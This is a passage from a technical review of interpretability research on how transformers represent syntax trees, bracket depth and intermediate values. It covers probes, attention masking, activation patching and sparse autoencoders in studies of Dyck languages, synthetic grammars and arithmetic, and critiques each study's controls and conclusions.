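If accuracy falls, later parts of the model relied on something in those directions. Deleting r random directions shows how much damage the surgery does on its own. These are the losses in accuracy for the distance probe, as fractions of 1, in a model with 64 dimensions:

| Directions removed | From the distance probe | At random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
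| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Removing the probe's two leading directions did not reduce performance, while removing two random directions reduced it by about 20 points. A random direction usually overlaps slightly with the information the model uses, but the probe's leading directions apparently don't. Removing depth was also harmless in four models trained on harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types or a maximum depth of 18, even though the depth probe worked well in those models (R² between 0.71 and 0.89).

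With 16 or 32 directions, the results vary widely between runs. The standard deviation is 0.447 for 16 directions and 0.458 for 32. These values would result if a third of the runs with 16 directions and half of those with 32 lost nearly all their accuracy and the others lost none. So the larger subspaces sometimes contain something essential to the model's accuracy.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model does not need depth or distance for its predictions. This conclusion is poorly supported for distance, because the probe's leading directions predict distance so poorly that removing them may leave most of the information about it in place.

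Another difficulty is that the accuracy measure counts only whether the model predicts the right type of closing bracket, which does not depend on depth once the model has found the matching opening bracket. Depth matters for two other rules: a string can end only at depth 0, and the next symbol must be a closing bracket at the maximum depth. A model could lose track of both rules and still have a perfect score.

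Their own results also suggest that removal is a weak test. When they removed the directions of the classifier for the top of the stack as well, accuracy fell much less than in the masking experiment below. But the output layer's only input is the final hidden state, so that state must contain the bracket's type. If removing a variable that the output needs has a modest effect, a null result for depth or distance can't prove that the model ignores it.

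### Masking one edge and patching activations

The second intervention acts on attention. For each token t, an attention head computes a query vector q from the token's hidden state, and it compares this with a key vector k from every token s up to that point. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that t gives to s is:

```
weight(t, s)  =  exp(qₜ · kₛ)  /  Σ over tokens u up to t   exp(qₜ · kᵤ)
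```

The head then adds up information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. When Sharma and colleagues' models have to predict a closing bracket, their second layer puts at least 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. Equal attention to all tokens would give that bracket about 1.3%.

To mask an edge, the experimenter sets one score qₜ · kₛ to minus infinity. Its weight becomes zero, and the other tokens share the difference. Masking the edge to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average in the harder languages, against 0.014 for a random edge. Subtracting each loss from the original accuracy shows how little remains:

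| Language | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after masking (%) | Guessing among k types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 99.99 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 99.81 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.93 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 99.86 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

Without that edge, the models do no better than random guessing. They seem to have no second route to the bracket's type.

The random edge is a weak control, though. If one token has 98% of the weight, a typical other token has a few hundredths of a percent, so masking it changes almost nothing. A stronger test would be to redirect the head's attention to a different opening bracket. If the head copies the type of the bracket it attends to, the model should then predict the matching closing bracket.

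Activation patching, the third intervention, locates the step at which the type arrives. It needs two runs of the same model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a correct string, and the experimenter saves its hidden states before and after each attention and feed-forward step.
2. In the corrupted run, one opening bracket has a different type, so the model predicts the wrong partner for it.
3. The experimenter copies one saved hidden state into the corrupted run, lets the model finish, and checks whether the original prediction returns.

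At the position where the model predicts the closing bracket, copying a state from after the second layer's attention always restored the prediction, while copying one from before it never did. Sharma and colleagues point out that the perfect recovery is inevitable, because nothing after the last attention step can bring in information from other positions. The failures before that step are more informative, because they mean that the first layer had not yet brought the bracket's type to this position.

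### What "not used" can mean

To attend to the matching bracket, the second layer first has to find it, and depth would be useful for that. Hayakawa and Sato's proof that a transformer can recognise Dyck languages relies on this. In their five-layer network, the second and third layers count the depth at each token, both as it is and with 1 added. The fourth layer then lets each closing bracket attend to the nearest opening bracket whose depth equals its own depth plus 1:

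```
token                (    [    {    }    ]    )
depth                1    2    3    2    1    0
depth plus 1                        3    2    1
```

Here `]` has the value 2 and attends to `[`, the nearest opening bracket at depth 2. The network needs depth to find this match, but removing depth afterward would not change which type of bracket `]` attends to.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that something similar happens in their trained models. They mapped the probe's directions through the model's query and key matrices, then removed the resulting directions from the queries and keys. The attention weight on the matching bracket, normally about 0.98, fell by 0.78 with 8 directions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Keeping only those directions also disrupted the attention, so the head depends on them but not on them alone. Sharma and colleagues conclude that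 the attention mechanism probably uses the geometry that the probes found.

They report no comparison with random directions in this experiment. Removing 8 random directions from the hidden states cut accuracy by almost half, so random removal might well have harmed the attention too. Even so, the result makes "not used" a misleading label for depth and distance. The probes read the last layer, and the removal seems to take place there too. If so, it can affect only the output layer, and the experiment shows that this layer can predict the right bracket without those directions, but not that the model found the bracket without them.

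Ji and colleagues intervened earlier in the network and got a large effect. From Pythia-1B's hidden states they fitted 24 directions that encode which type of bracket, if any, occupies each place on the stack. They removed these directions from the output of eight components in layers 1 to 5, which come before the attention heads in layers 7 to 14 that retrieve the bracket's type. On strings from Dyck-(4, 16), accuracy at closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. When they removed random subspaces of the same size instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6%.

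The starting accuracy of 61.4% looks low because a new opening bracket is also legal at most of these positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, the model ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Ji and colleagues also checked that the removal had erased the intended information. A classifier's accuracy on the lowest bracket of the stack fell from 79% to 45% after the removal, while removing random directions left it at 79%. On 177 brackets from natural contexts, removing the stack directions cut the model's accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

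So a pretrained model can depend on an internal record of the open brackets in its input. But that record contains the brackets' types as well as their number, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses tree distances.

Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on Pythia models of six sizes at eight points in training. The probes were almost perfect from the earliest checkpoint, but pushing hidden states along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint. The tasks involved choosing answers, not brackets. A direction that separates two classes well may not be the one that later layers respond to.

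### When depth is the answer

The opposite result, that depth is a necessary variable, comes from languages whose output depends directly on depth. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn, 2025) studied models of counter languages, which a machine can recognise by counting. One is Dyck-1, which has a single type of bracket and no limit on depth. The others are the Shuffle-k languages, which freely interleave k Dyck-1 strings. For example, `([)]` is a valid Shuffle-2 string because its round and square brackets each balance.

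Tiwari and colleagues found that probes could read the depth of each bracket type from the hidden states. They call these representations stack-like, but a separate count for each type is enough for this language, because brackets of different types can cross. Dyck-2 would also require the model to know which type opened last. Crossing pairs don't fit in a single tree, so the result is evidence that models keep counts, not that they represent nesting.

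Singh repeated the probing on one-layer models and reports a selectivity of 49 to 86 percentage points, depending on the language. But Singh's control is easier to beat than Hewitt and Liang's. Singh trains the control probe on randomly altered labels and tests it on the real ones, so it can hardly do better than guessing. High selectivity therefore shows that depth is decodable, but doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

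Tiwari and colleagues made no claim about whether the models use these depths, so Singh tested this. The model's task is to list every token that can legally come next. Singh removed the most important direction of each depth probe from the final hidden state, just before the output layer. The share of strings on which the model made no mistakes fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

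That measure exaggerates the damage, because a single mistake makes the whole string count as wrong. A model that has a 90% chance of getting each position right, independently of the others, completes only 0.5% of 50-token strings without an error. Singh finds that accuracy per position also drops, so the direction does matter, but much less than the near-zero figure suggests.

Singh's result is compatible with that of Sharma and colleagues. In a Shuffle language, a closing bracket is legal exactly when the depth for its type is at least 1, so the output layer needs depth. It can predict the right closing bracket in a Dyck string from only the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. Both models encode depth, but removing it just before the output hurts performance only on the Shuffle language, where the answer depends on depth.

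### More than one solution

Models can produce correct outputs for the same language in different ways. When Sharma and colleagues trained further copies of their model from different random starting weights, one copy reached similar accuracy but found the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second. A researcher who studied only that copy would have given a different account of how transformers match brackets.

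The differences can go deeper than the choice of layer. Ji and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2023) in which trained networks solve bounded Dyck languages without stack-like attention. It is easy to see how a head could do so while giving all tokens the same weight. Suppose the first layer provides each bracket's type and level, and each closing bracket contributes the exact opposite of its partner's vector:

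```
token            (     [     {     }
contribution    +a    +b    +c    −c        total:  a + b
```

Completed pairs cancel, so only open brackets remain in the total. Here b stands for a square bracket at level 2, the deepest one still open, so the next closing bracket must be `]`. With a separate direction for every type and level, this solution would need 200 dimensions for Dyck-(20, 10), but Sharma and colleagues' models have at most 64. Hayakawa and Sato note that Wen and colleagues' two-layer construction requires a width that grows with k²m², while the width of their own construction grows only with the logarithm of k.

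Masking could be misleading about such a model. Hiding `[` would leave only a, and the model would wrongly predict `)`. Accuracy would collapse just as it does in a model that attends to a single token, even though this model gives every token the same weight. Hiding `{` would leave an uncancelled −c, which might also cause errors. The collapse alone therefore wouldn't show that Sharma and colleagues' models look up one bracket, but the harmless random edges in their experiment and the attention weights together do.

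Their last experiment used English words in a fixed template. The model read a subject followed by up to three prepositional phrases, as in "the key near the boxes", and had to choose a singular or plural verb. It chose correctly 99.2% to 99.4% of the time. A probe for the subject's number remained at least 99% accurate on unfamiliar sentences, but a probe for the number of intervening phrases failed on them, with an R² of −12.3.

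Sharma and colleagues present this as the same gap between decodable and causally used information. But the number of phrases has no bearing on the verb, so a model doesn't need to use it. They also report no test in which they removed either variable from the hidden states, so the pilot adds little to the case against depth and distance. It does support the finding about attention. In three of four copies of the model, masking the second layer's edge from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth copy found the subject partly in its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when they masked the edge in both layers.

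## Probing models trained on larger synthetic grammars and nested expressions

Even when researchers know every rule of a grammar, a string can have more than one valid tree. The generator records only the tree it used, so a probe that recovers a different valid tree loses points. The highest score any probe can reach may therefore be below 100%, and researchers can calculate that maximum for a synthetic language.

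### Span probabilities and the ceiling

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives each rule a probability, and the probabilities for each symbol add up to 1. This one starts from VP, a verb phrase:

```
VP → VP PP   0.4        NP → NP PP        0.2
VP → V NP    0.6        NP → stars        0.4
PP → P NP    1          NP → telescopes   0.4
V  → saw     1          P  → with         1
```

It can produce "saw stars with telescopes" in two ways. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules (the drawings leave out nodes above single words):

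```
telescopes used for seeing          stars that have telescopes

VP                                  VP
├─ VP                               ├─ saw
│  ├─ saw                           └─ NP
│  └─ stars                            ├─ stars
└─ PP                                  └─ PP
   ├─ with                                ├─ with
   └─ telescopes                          └─ telescopes

0.4 · 0.6 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.0384      0.6 · 0.2 · 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.0192
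```

The string's total probability is 0.0576, and two thirds of that comes from the left tree. Listing every tree is easy here but hopeless for a sentence with thousands of them. The inside-outside algorithm avoids the list by working on spans, which are runs of neighbouring words. The inside probability is the chance that a symbol produces exactly the words of a span. The outside probability is the chance of producing everything around the span, with that symbol left in the gap. Their product, divided by the probability of the whole string, is the probability that the span is a constituent with that label:

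| Span | Inside | Outside | Product | Span probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saw stars (VP) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.0384 | 2/3 |
| stars with telescopes (NP) | 0.032 | 0.6 | 0.0192 | 1/3 |
| with telescopes (PP) | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.0576 | 1 |

The last row shows how the method sums over trees. The outside probability of "with telescopes" is 0.096 from the left tree plus 0.048 from the right one.

A model computes the same hidden states every time it reads this string, so a probe always returns the same tree. The best tree to return is the left one, which matches the generator's record in two thirds of cases. In the remaining third, two of its three spans are still correct, including the whole string. The best possible average F1 is therefore 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 2/3 = 8/9, or about 0.89. A distance probe has a similar limit, because "saw" and "stars" are two edges apart in the left tree and three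 in the right one. This limit remains even if the model has read the whole string, unlike the limit on decoder-only models.

Not all ambiguity lowers the ceiling. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) distinguishes local ambiguity, where part of a string allows a reading that the rest may rule out, from global ambiguity, where the whole string has several readings. Its grammars rewrite each symbol as two or three others, and no two symbols can produce the same pair or triple. Even so, one small example grammar gives the string `efdef` two complete trees, because nothing marks where one group ends and the next begins. Using fewer rules keeps global ambiguity low. But the paper counts a string as globally ambiguous only if its trees have different root symbols, so low global ambiguity does not guarantee that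 each string has a single tree.

Researchers can also rule out ambiguity altogether. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses a grammar in which every symbol has exactly two children and every string has one recoverable tree. But this grammar would be a poor test for a structural probe, because all the strings have 32 tokens and the same tree shape. The tree distance between the fifth and ninth tokens, for example, never changes, so a probe could learn every distance from position alone.

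### A grammar fitted to English

In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) compare their probes with an exact algorithm on the same trees. They generated ten million sentences, averaging 25 words, from a grammar with about 1,600 symbols fitted to the Penn Treebank. They then trained models with RoBERTa's architecture to fill in masked words in these sentences. The sentences have roughly English syntax, but each word depends only on the symbol above it in the tree, so meaning gives no clue to the structure. The resulting corpus is close to the artificial treebank that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell proposed.

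The tree probe works on neighbouring words, as AST-Probe does. For each word it predicts whether the lowest common ancestor with the next word is deeper or shallower than the one with the previous word, and by how much. A simple procedure turns these differences into an unlabelled tree. The probe's input is the word's hidden state together with that of the end-of-sentence marker. These are the F1 scores, averaged over sentences, for the best layer of a model with 12 layers:

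| Probe trained on | Tested on | Linear probe | Small neural network | Exact algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Generated text | 71.3 | 73.7 | 81.6 |
| Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank | 69.3 | 71.3 | 78.8 |
| Generated text | Penn Treebank | 64.3 | 67.0 | 78.8 |

(In the last row Zhao and colleagues print 81.6 for the exact algorithm, but the test sentences are the same as in the row above.)

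The exact algorithm uses all of the grammar's rules and probabilities, but it still misses 18% of the spans in text generated from that grammar. The linear probe reaches about 87% of the algorithm's score of 81.6. The best achievable score may be somewhat higher, because the algorithm rates each span by its single most likely label even though the scoring ignores labels. It therefore undervalues spans whose probability is spread over several of the 1,600 symbols. On the treebank, 78.8 is a benchmark rather than an upper limit, because the annotators did not use this grammar to produce their trees.

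The neural network scores 73.7 on the trained model's best layer but only 39.1 on the vectors before the first layer. When Zhao and colleagues added the vectors of each word's two neighbours, also from before the first layer, it reached 62.7, so three adjacent words are enough to come within 11 points of the best layer. Short spans dominate the F1 score, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and local information is often enough to identify them. Their main experiments include no random-weight baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point gap comes from training.

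A control task with random labels, like Hewitt and Liang's, gave more reassuring results. On layer 9, a linear probe predicted the real depth differences with 80.1% accuracy and the random labels with 59.5%. Before the first layer, it did better on the random labels (75.8% against 60.6%). So memorising words cannot account for the probe's scores in later layers.

Zhao and colleagues also trained probes to predict span probabilities from the last-layer hidden states of a span's first and last words. This target avoids the ceiling, since a string has only one set of span probabilities however many trees it has. On treebank sentences, the predictions correlated with the exact values as follows:

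| Words in the span | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The rank correlation for the neural network is much lower, at 0.43 for ten-word spans. Most ten-word spans have almost no chance of being constituents, so many of the ranks may depend on tiny differences between probabilities near zero. On long spans, the probe seems to do little more than separate likely constituents from unlikely ones.

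These correlations do not show that the trained models run the inside-outside algorithm. They probably run a shorter computation that yields similar numbers. Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the best possible predictions of masked words in such text, and that a transformer can execute it. But their construction needs about two layers per word, or 50 for an average sentence, while the trained models have at most 12, and the probe's F1 nearly levels off by layer 3 or 4.

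### Three tokens and hundreds of positions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, consider the treebank's grammar too easy, because a GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. They wrote grammars whose strings contain only the tokens 1, 2 and 3. Six rounds of rewriting lead from the root to the tokens, each symbol becomes two or three others, and a string can have up to 729 tokens. Two of the lowest-level symbols in one grammar have these rules:

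```
8 → 3 1 1  |  1 2    |  3 3 1
9 → 1 2 1  |  3 3    |  1 1
```

The tokens `1 2 1` may be a complete 9, or an 8 followed by the first token of something else. Unlike a bracket or a keyword in code, no token here indicates its place in the tree by itself.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained decoder-only models the size of GPT-2 small on these strings and compared their predictions with the exact next-token probabilities. On the hardest grammar, the average divergence (0 is a perfect match) was 0.0046 for the standard GPT and 0.0004 for a version that encodes relative positions. They therefore knew before probing that the models had learned the language.

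Their probe predicts the symbol above each token at every level of the tree, and also whether the token is the last one of a constituent. It reads the hidden states of the whole string:

```
prediction for token i  =  Σ over heads r   Σ over tokens k   wᵣ(i, k) · fᵣ(hₖ)
```

Each fᵣ is a linear map. The weights wᵣ(i, k) depend only on the two positions and not on the tokens there, so the probe is still linear in the hidden states. Reading the whole string gets around the left-to-right limit, but it also lets the probe itself gather evidence from hundreds of tokens, which makes the random-weight baseline essential. These are the accuracies for ancestor symbols on the hardest grammar, in per cent:

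| Steps above the tokens | Standard GPT | GPT, relative positions | GPT, uniform attention | DeBERTa | GPT, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 98.2 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.2 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 (just below the root) | 85.9 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

Training clearly improves probe accuracy, most of all in the middle of the tree. High accuracy near the root is weaker evidence of learning. In another of the grammars, a GPT with random weights already reaches 92.8% at the top level, probably because the root has few rules and a token's position narrows down the options.

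The table does not report results for the exact algorithm, so it is hard to tell which errors are avoidable. DeBERTa, a BERT variant, beats every GPT at two and three steps, so ambiguity cannot explain all the GPTs' errors there. Closer to the root, the versions with relative positions and uniform attention both reach only about 93%, which could be the best possible accuracy or reflect a weakness they share.

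DeBERTa's scores fall steeply towards the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a model trained to fill in masked tokens usually needs only about 20 tokens of context and never needs the upper levels of the tree. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' results, since their sentences are short and DeBERTa scores at least 99.7% at every level on the easiest of Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars. CodeBERT also learned from masked tokens, so it may represent single expressions better than the overall layout of a long program.

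#### The link to dynamic programming

In the GPT models, a probe can recover a constituent's symbol from the hidden state of its last token and the tokens next to it. Allen-Zhu and Li connect this to dynamic programming, the standard way to parse an ambiguous grammar, which stores the result for each short span and combines stored results into longer ones:

```
tokens k+1 to i can form a b
tokens i+1 to j can form a c        →   tokens k+1 to j can form an a
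the grammar has the rule a → b c
```

If the result for b is stored at token i and the result for c at token j, a model at token j must retrieve the result for b from token i. Allen-Zhu and Li found attention patterns that fit this account. After they subtracted the average attention for each distance, the last tokens of constituents attended unusually strongly to the nearest earlier tokens that also ended constituents.

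They did not test the effect of blocking this attention, but two of their model versions come close to such a test. In one, attention depends only on relative position, and in the other it is a uniform average over windows of fixed length, so neither can direct attention specifically to the ends of constituents. The uniform version still encodes ancestor symbols at least as well as the standard GPT and matches the true probabilities better (a divergence of 0.0011 versus 0.0046). Attention between constituent ends may improve the predictions, since the version with relative positions did best, but a model can evidently encode the tree without it. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) cites these probes as showing that transformers simulate a dynamic program, but the probes support only the weaker claim that the models store the results such a program would need.

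### One layer per level

In *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026) partly explain why a linear probe should recover these symbols. For grammars of a fixed depth d, they construct a transformer with d blocks and 5d + 7 further feed-forward layers that puts almost no probability on illegal next tokens. Each block moves up one level of the tree. Attention gathers the children of a node, and a feed-forward network looks up their parent in a stored list of rules. The network then writes the parent into a separate coordinate, where a linear probe could read it.

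The construction fits several of Allen-Zhu and Li's results. Its number of layers grows with the depth of the grammar, not with the length of the string as in Zhao and colleagues' construction, so a model with relatively few layers can handle hundreds of tokens. The attention in this construction also depends only on position, which shows in principle how a GPT without content-based attention could encode the symbols.

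But the theorem does not strictly cover those grammars. It requires all the rules for a symbol to have the same length, and the symbol 9 above has rules of two and three tokens. It also uses a separate attention head in each block for every possible tree shape. If every node may have two or three children, the number of shapes follows from

```
shapes(n)  =  shapes(n − 1)²  +  shapes(n − 1)³        shapes(0) = 1
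```

This gives 2, 12 and 1,872 shapes for the first three depths and about 10⁸⁸ for depth six, while GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The trained models must use a more efficient method. Nandakumar and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and leave open how training could produce such a network.

Models do seem to use one layer per level of the grammar when the tree never changes shape. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained decoder-only models to predict the last token of strings from a grammar with three levels of rules. When every node had three children, a three-layer model reached the best possible score, and each layer brought its prediction up to the next level of the grammar. When nodes could have two or three children, Parley could not get a three-layer model to the best score,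 even with wider layers and longer training, but models with 6 and 12 layers reached it.

In those deeper models, linear probes could read the highest of the tested symbols only from about the middle layer onwards. Prediction of the last token then improved over the second half of the network. Parley compares this to the inside pass, which builds up constituents, followed by the outside pass, which uses them to revise predictions based on local context. The symbols also appeared in order during training, each as the loss dropped to a new plateau that Parley had calculated in advance.

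The match with the calculated plateaus is stronger evidence than a probe score alone because it links a symbol's appearance to a specific gain in prediction, but Parley did not remove the symbols to see whether the gain disappears. The symbol probes also used only strings in which every node has three children. Only about one in 8,000 training strings had this shape, so the model had to generalise, but the probes never had to find where a constituent ends.

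### Nesting and intermediate values

A model processing an arithmetic expression may encode how its parts are grouped, the value of each part, or both. The expressions `(4 + 2) / 3` and `(5 + 4) / 3` have the same nesting, but the sums inside the parentheses are 6 and 9. A probe that recovers these sums therefore doesn't necessarily recover the syntax tree.

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, looked for the values of partial results in two six-layer transformers trained on 112 million maths problems. One was a standard transformer, and the other had an added mechanism for representing structure. They wrote six templates, such as `(x₁ + x₂) / x₃`, and filled them with single digits to make about 200 problems. Within each template, they compared the model's vectors for the same operator across problems and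 tested whether problems with similar partial results had vectors close together.

Across all templates, the distance between operator vectors correlated with the difference between their partial results at 0.31 in both models. The correlation with the results of other operators in the same problem was 0.12 in one model and 0.17 in the other. The vectors therefore carry information about their own operator's part of the expression, but this does not show that they contain its value. A `+` vector that stored 4 and 2 separately would also be close to the vectors of problems with similar sums. For independent random digits, storing the two numbers separately would alone give a correlation of roughly 0.6, higher than for any `+` in the experiment.

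Results on the template `x₁ + x₂ * x₃` cast further doubt on whether the models use these representations to reach the answer. The structured model answered 92% of problems correctly and the standard one 38%, yet the vectors for `*` tracked the product better in the standard model (0.25 against 0.13). If the models relied on this information, one would expect the vectors in the more accurate model to track the product better.

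The distances Russin and colleagues measured between vectors are unrelated to tree distance, because they compare vectors from different problems, and all the problems in a template have the same tree. The closest thing to evidence of nesting is that the vectors for digits inside the parentheses also carried some information about the digits' sum. But a larger digit tends to make a larger sum, so any vector that encodes its own digit would carry some information about the sum.

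Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a model uses its intermediate values. Their transformer receives three numbers, N, B and D, and returns the digit that multiplies Bᴰ when N is written in base B. For N = 25, B = 3 and D = 1, the answer is 2, because 25 = 2·3² + 2·3¹ + 1. A person might first divide 25 by 3, drop the remainder to get 8, and then take the remainder of 8 divided by 3. Linear probes found the intermediate values of such a calculation in the model. But when Darade and Thorat traced the route from the input D to the output, they found that only information about D mattered along it. The intermediate values also depend on N and B, so this route does not carry them. Other parts of the model could still use them.

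### Sparse autoencoders and the counter

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for structure without training it on syntax trees. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct each hidden state from a few active features, called latents, and researchers then inspect which inputs activate each latent. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to two-layer transformers trained on a bracket language, a small English grammar and arithmetic expressions in prefix notation.

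Prefix notation puts each operator before its operands, so it needs no brackets. To generate a valid expression, it is enough to count how many complete expressions are still missing. The count starts at 1, an operator with n operands adds n − 1, and a digit subtracts 1. For `+ 4 * 2 3`:

```
token              start    +    4    *    2    3
still missing      1        2    1    2    1    0
```

Menon and colleagues found a latent that is active exactly when the count is 1. They fixed this latent at its maximum, at zero or at the negative of its maximum while the model completed unfinished expressions. The model should have stopped too early or too late if it relied on the latent. It did neither, and in the examples they list, it supplied exactly the 1, 2, 4 or 8 missing expressions.

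The model must keep track of the count somehow, because more than 99% of its own expressions are valid. Most likely, other latents carry the same information, as may also have happened when removing depth from bracket models had no effect. The experiment therefore shows only that the model can do without one clearly interpretable latent, not that it ignores the count. The count also contains less information than the tree. In the example, it equals 1 after both `4` and `2`, although `2` is nested more deeply.

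Results for English were similar at first. Latents for adjectives, verbs and other parts of speech were easy to find, but changing them had no visible effect on the text. Menon and colleagues then added a training loss term that blends the latents of two tokens and penalises the autoencoder when the model's output differs from the same blend of the two original outputs. With this term, changing the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs steered the next word as expected, though strong changes made the text ungrammatical.

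The method found no such latents for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and none in the bracket and arithmetic languages. In this English grammar, a noun always follows an adjective, but the word after a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The added term therefore worked only where the model doesn't need sentence structure, so it is little help in testing whether a model uses a syntax tree.

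### The missing distance probe

None of these experiments on grammars and arithmetic trained a probe to predict tree distance:

| Study | What it looked for | Kind of target | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Depth differences between neighbouring gaps, span probabilities | Boundaries | No |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Ancestor symbols, ends of constituents | Labels and boundaries | No |
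| Parley | Hidden symbols, last token | Labels | No |
| Russin and colleagues | Partial results | Values | No |
| Darade and Thorat | Steps of a calculation | Values | Yes |
| Menon and colleagues | Missing expressions, parts of speech | Counts and labels | Yes |

No published study appears to have trained a distance probe on a model of an expression grammar. The textbook grammar for arithmetic would suit such a study. It is unambiguous, so the ceiling would be 100% for a model that reads the whole expression, and its trees vary in shape, so position alone would not be enough to recover them.

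The closest experiment is still by Dawes and colleagues, who used probes to recover distance and depth from Qwen models as the models traced paths through small binary trees. To test whether the models use this information, they removed five directions of the distance probe and one of the depth probe from a middle layer of a 14-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on the tree task collapsed. The effect carried over to ordinary maths problems, where removing the distance probe's directions lowered a chat model's accuracy by 33.8 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random directions.

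This is more direct evidence of causal use than exists for any distance probe on code, but the random directions are a weak comparison. Before training the probes, Dawes and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the ten directions in which they vary most. Removing six directions from within those ten is bound to do more damage than removing six at random from thousands. Their stricter baseline removed the six directions of greatest variation across the model's reasoning, chosen without reference to trees, and accuracy on the tree task fell by about the same amount.
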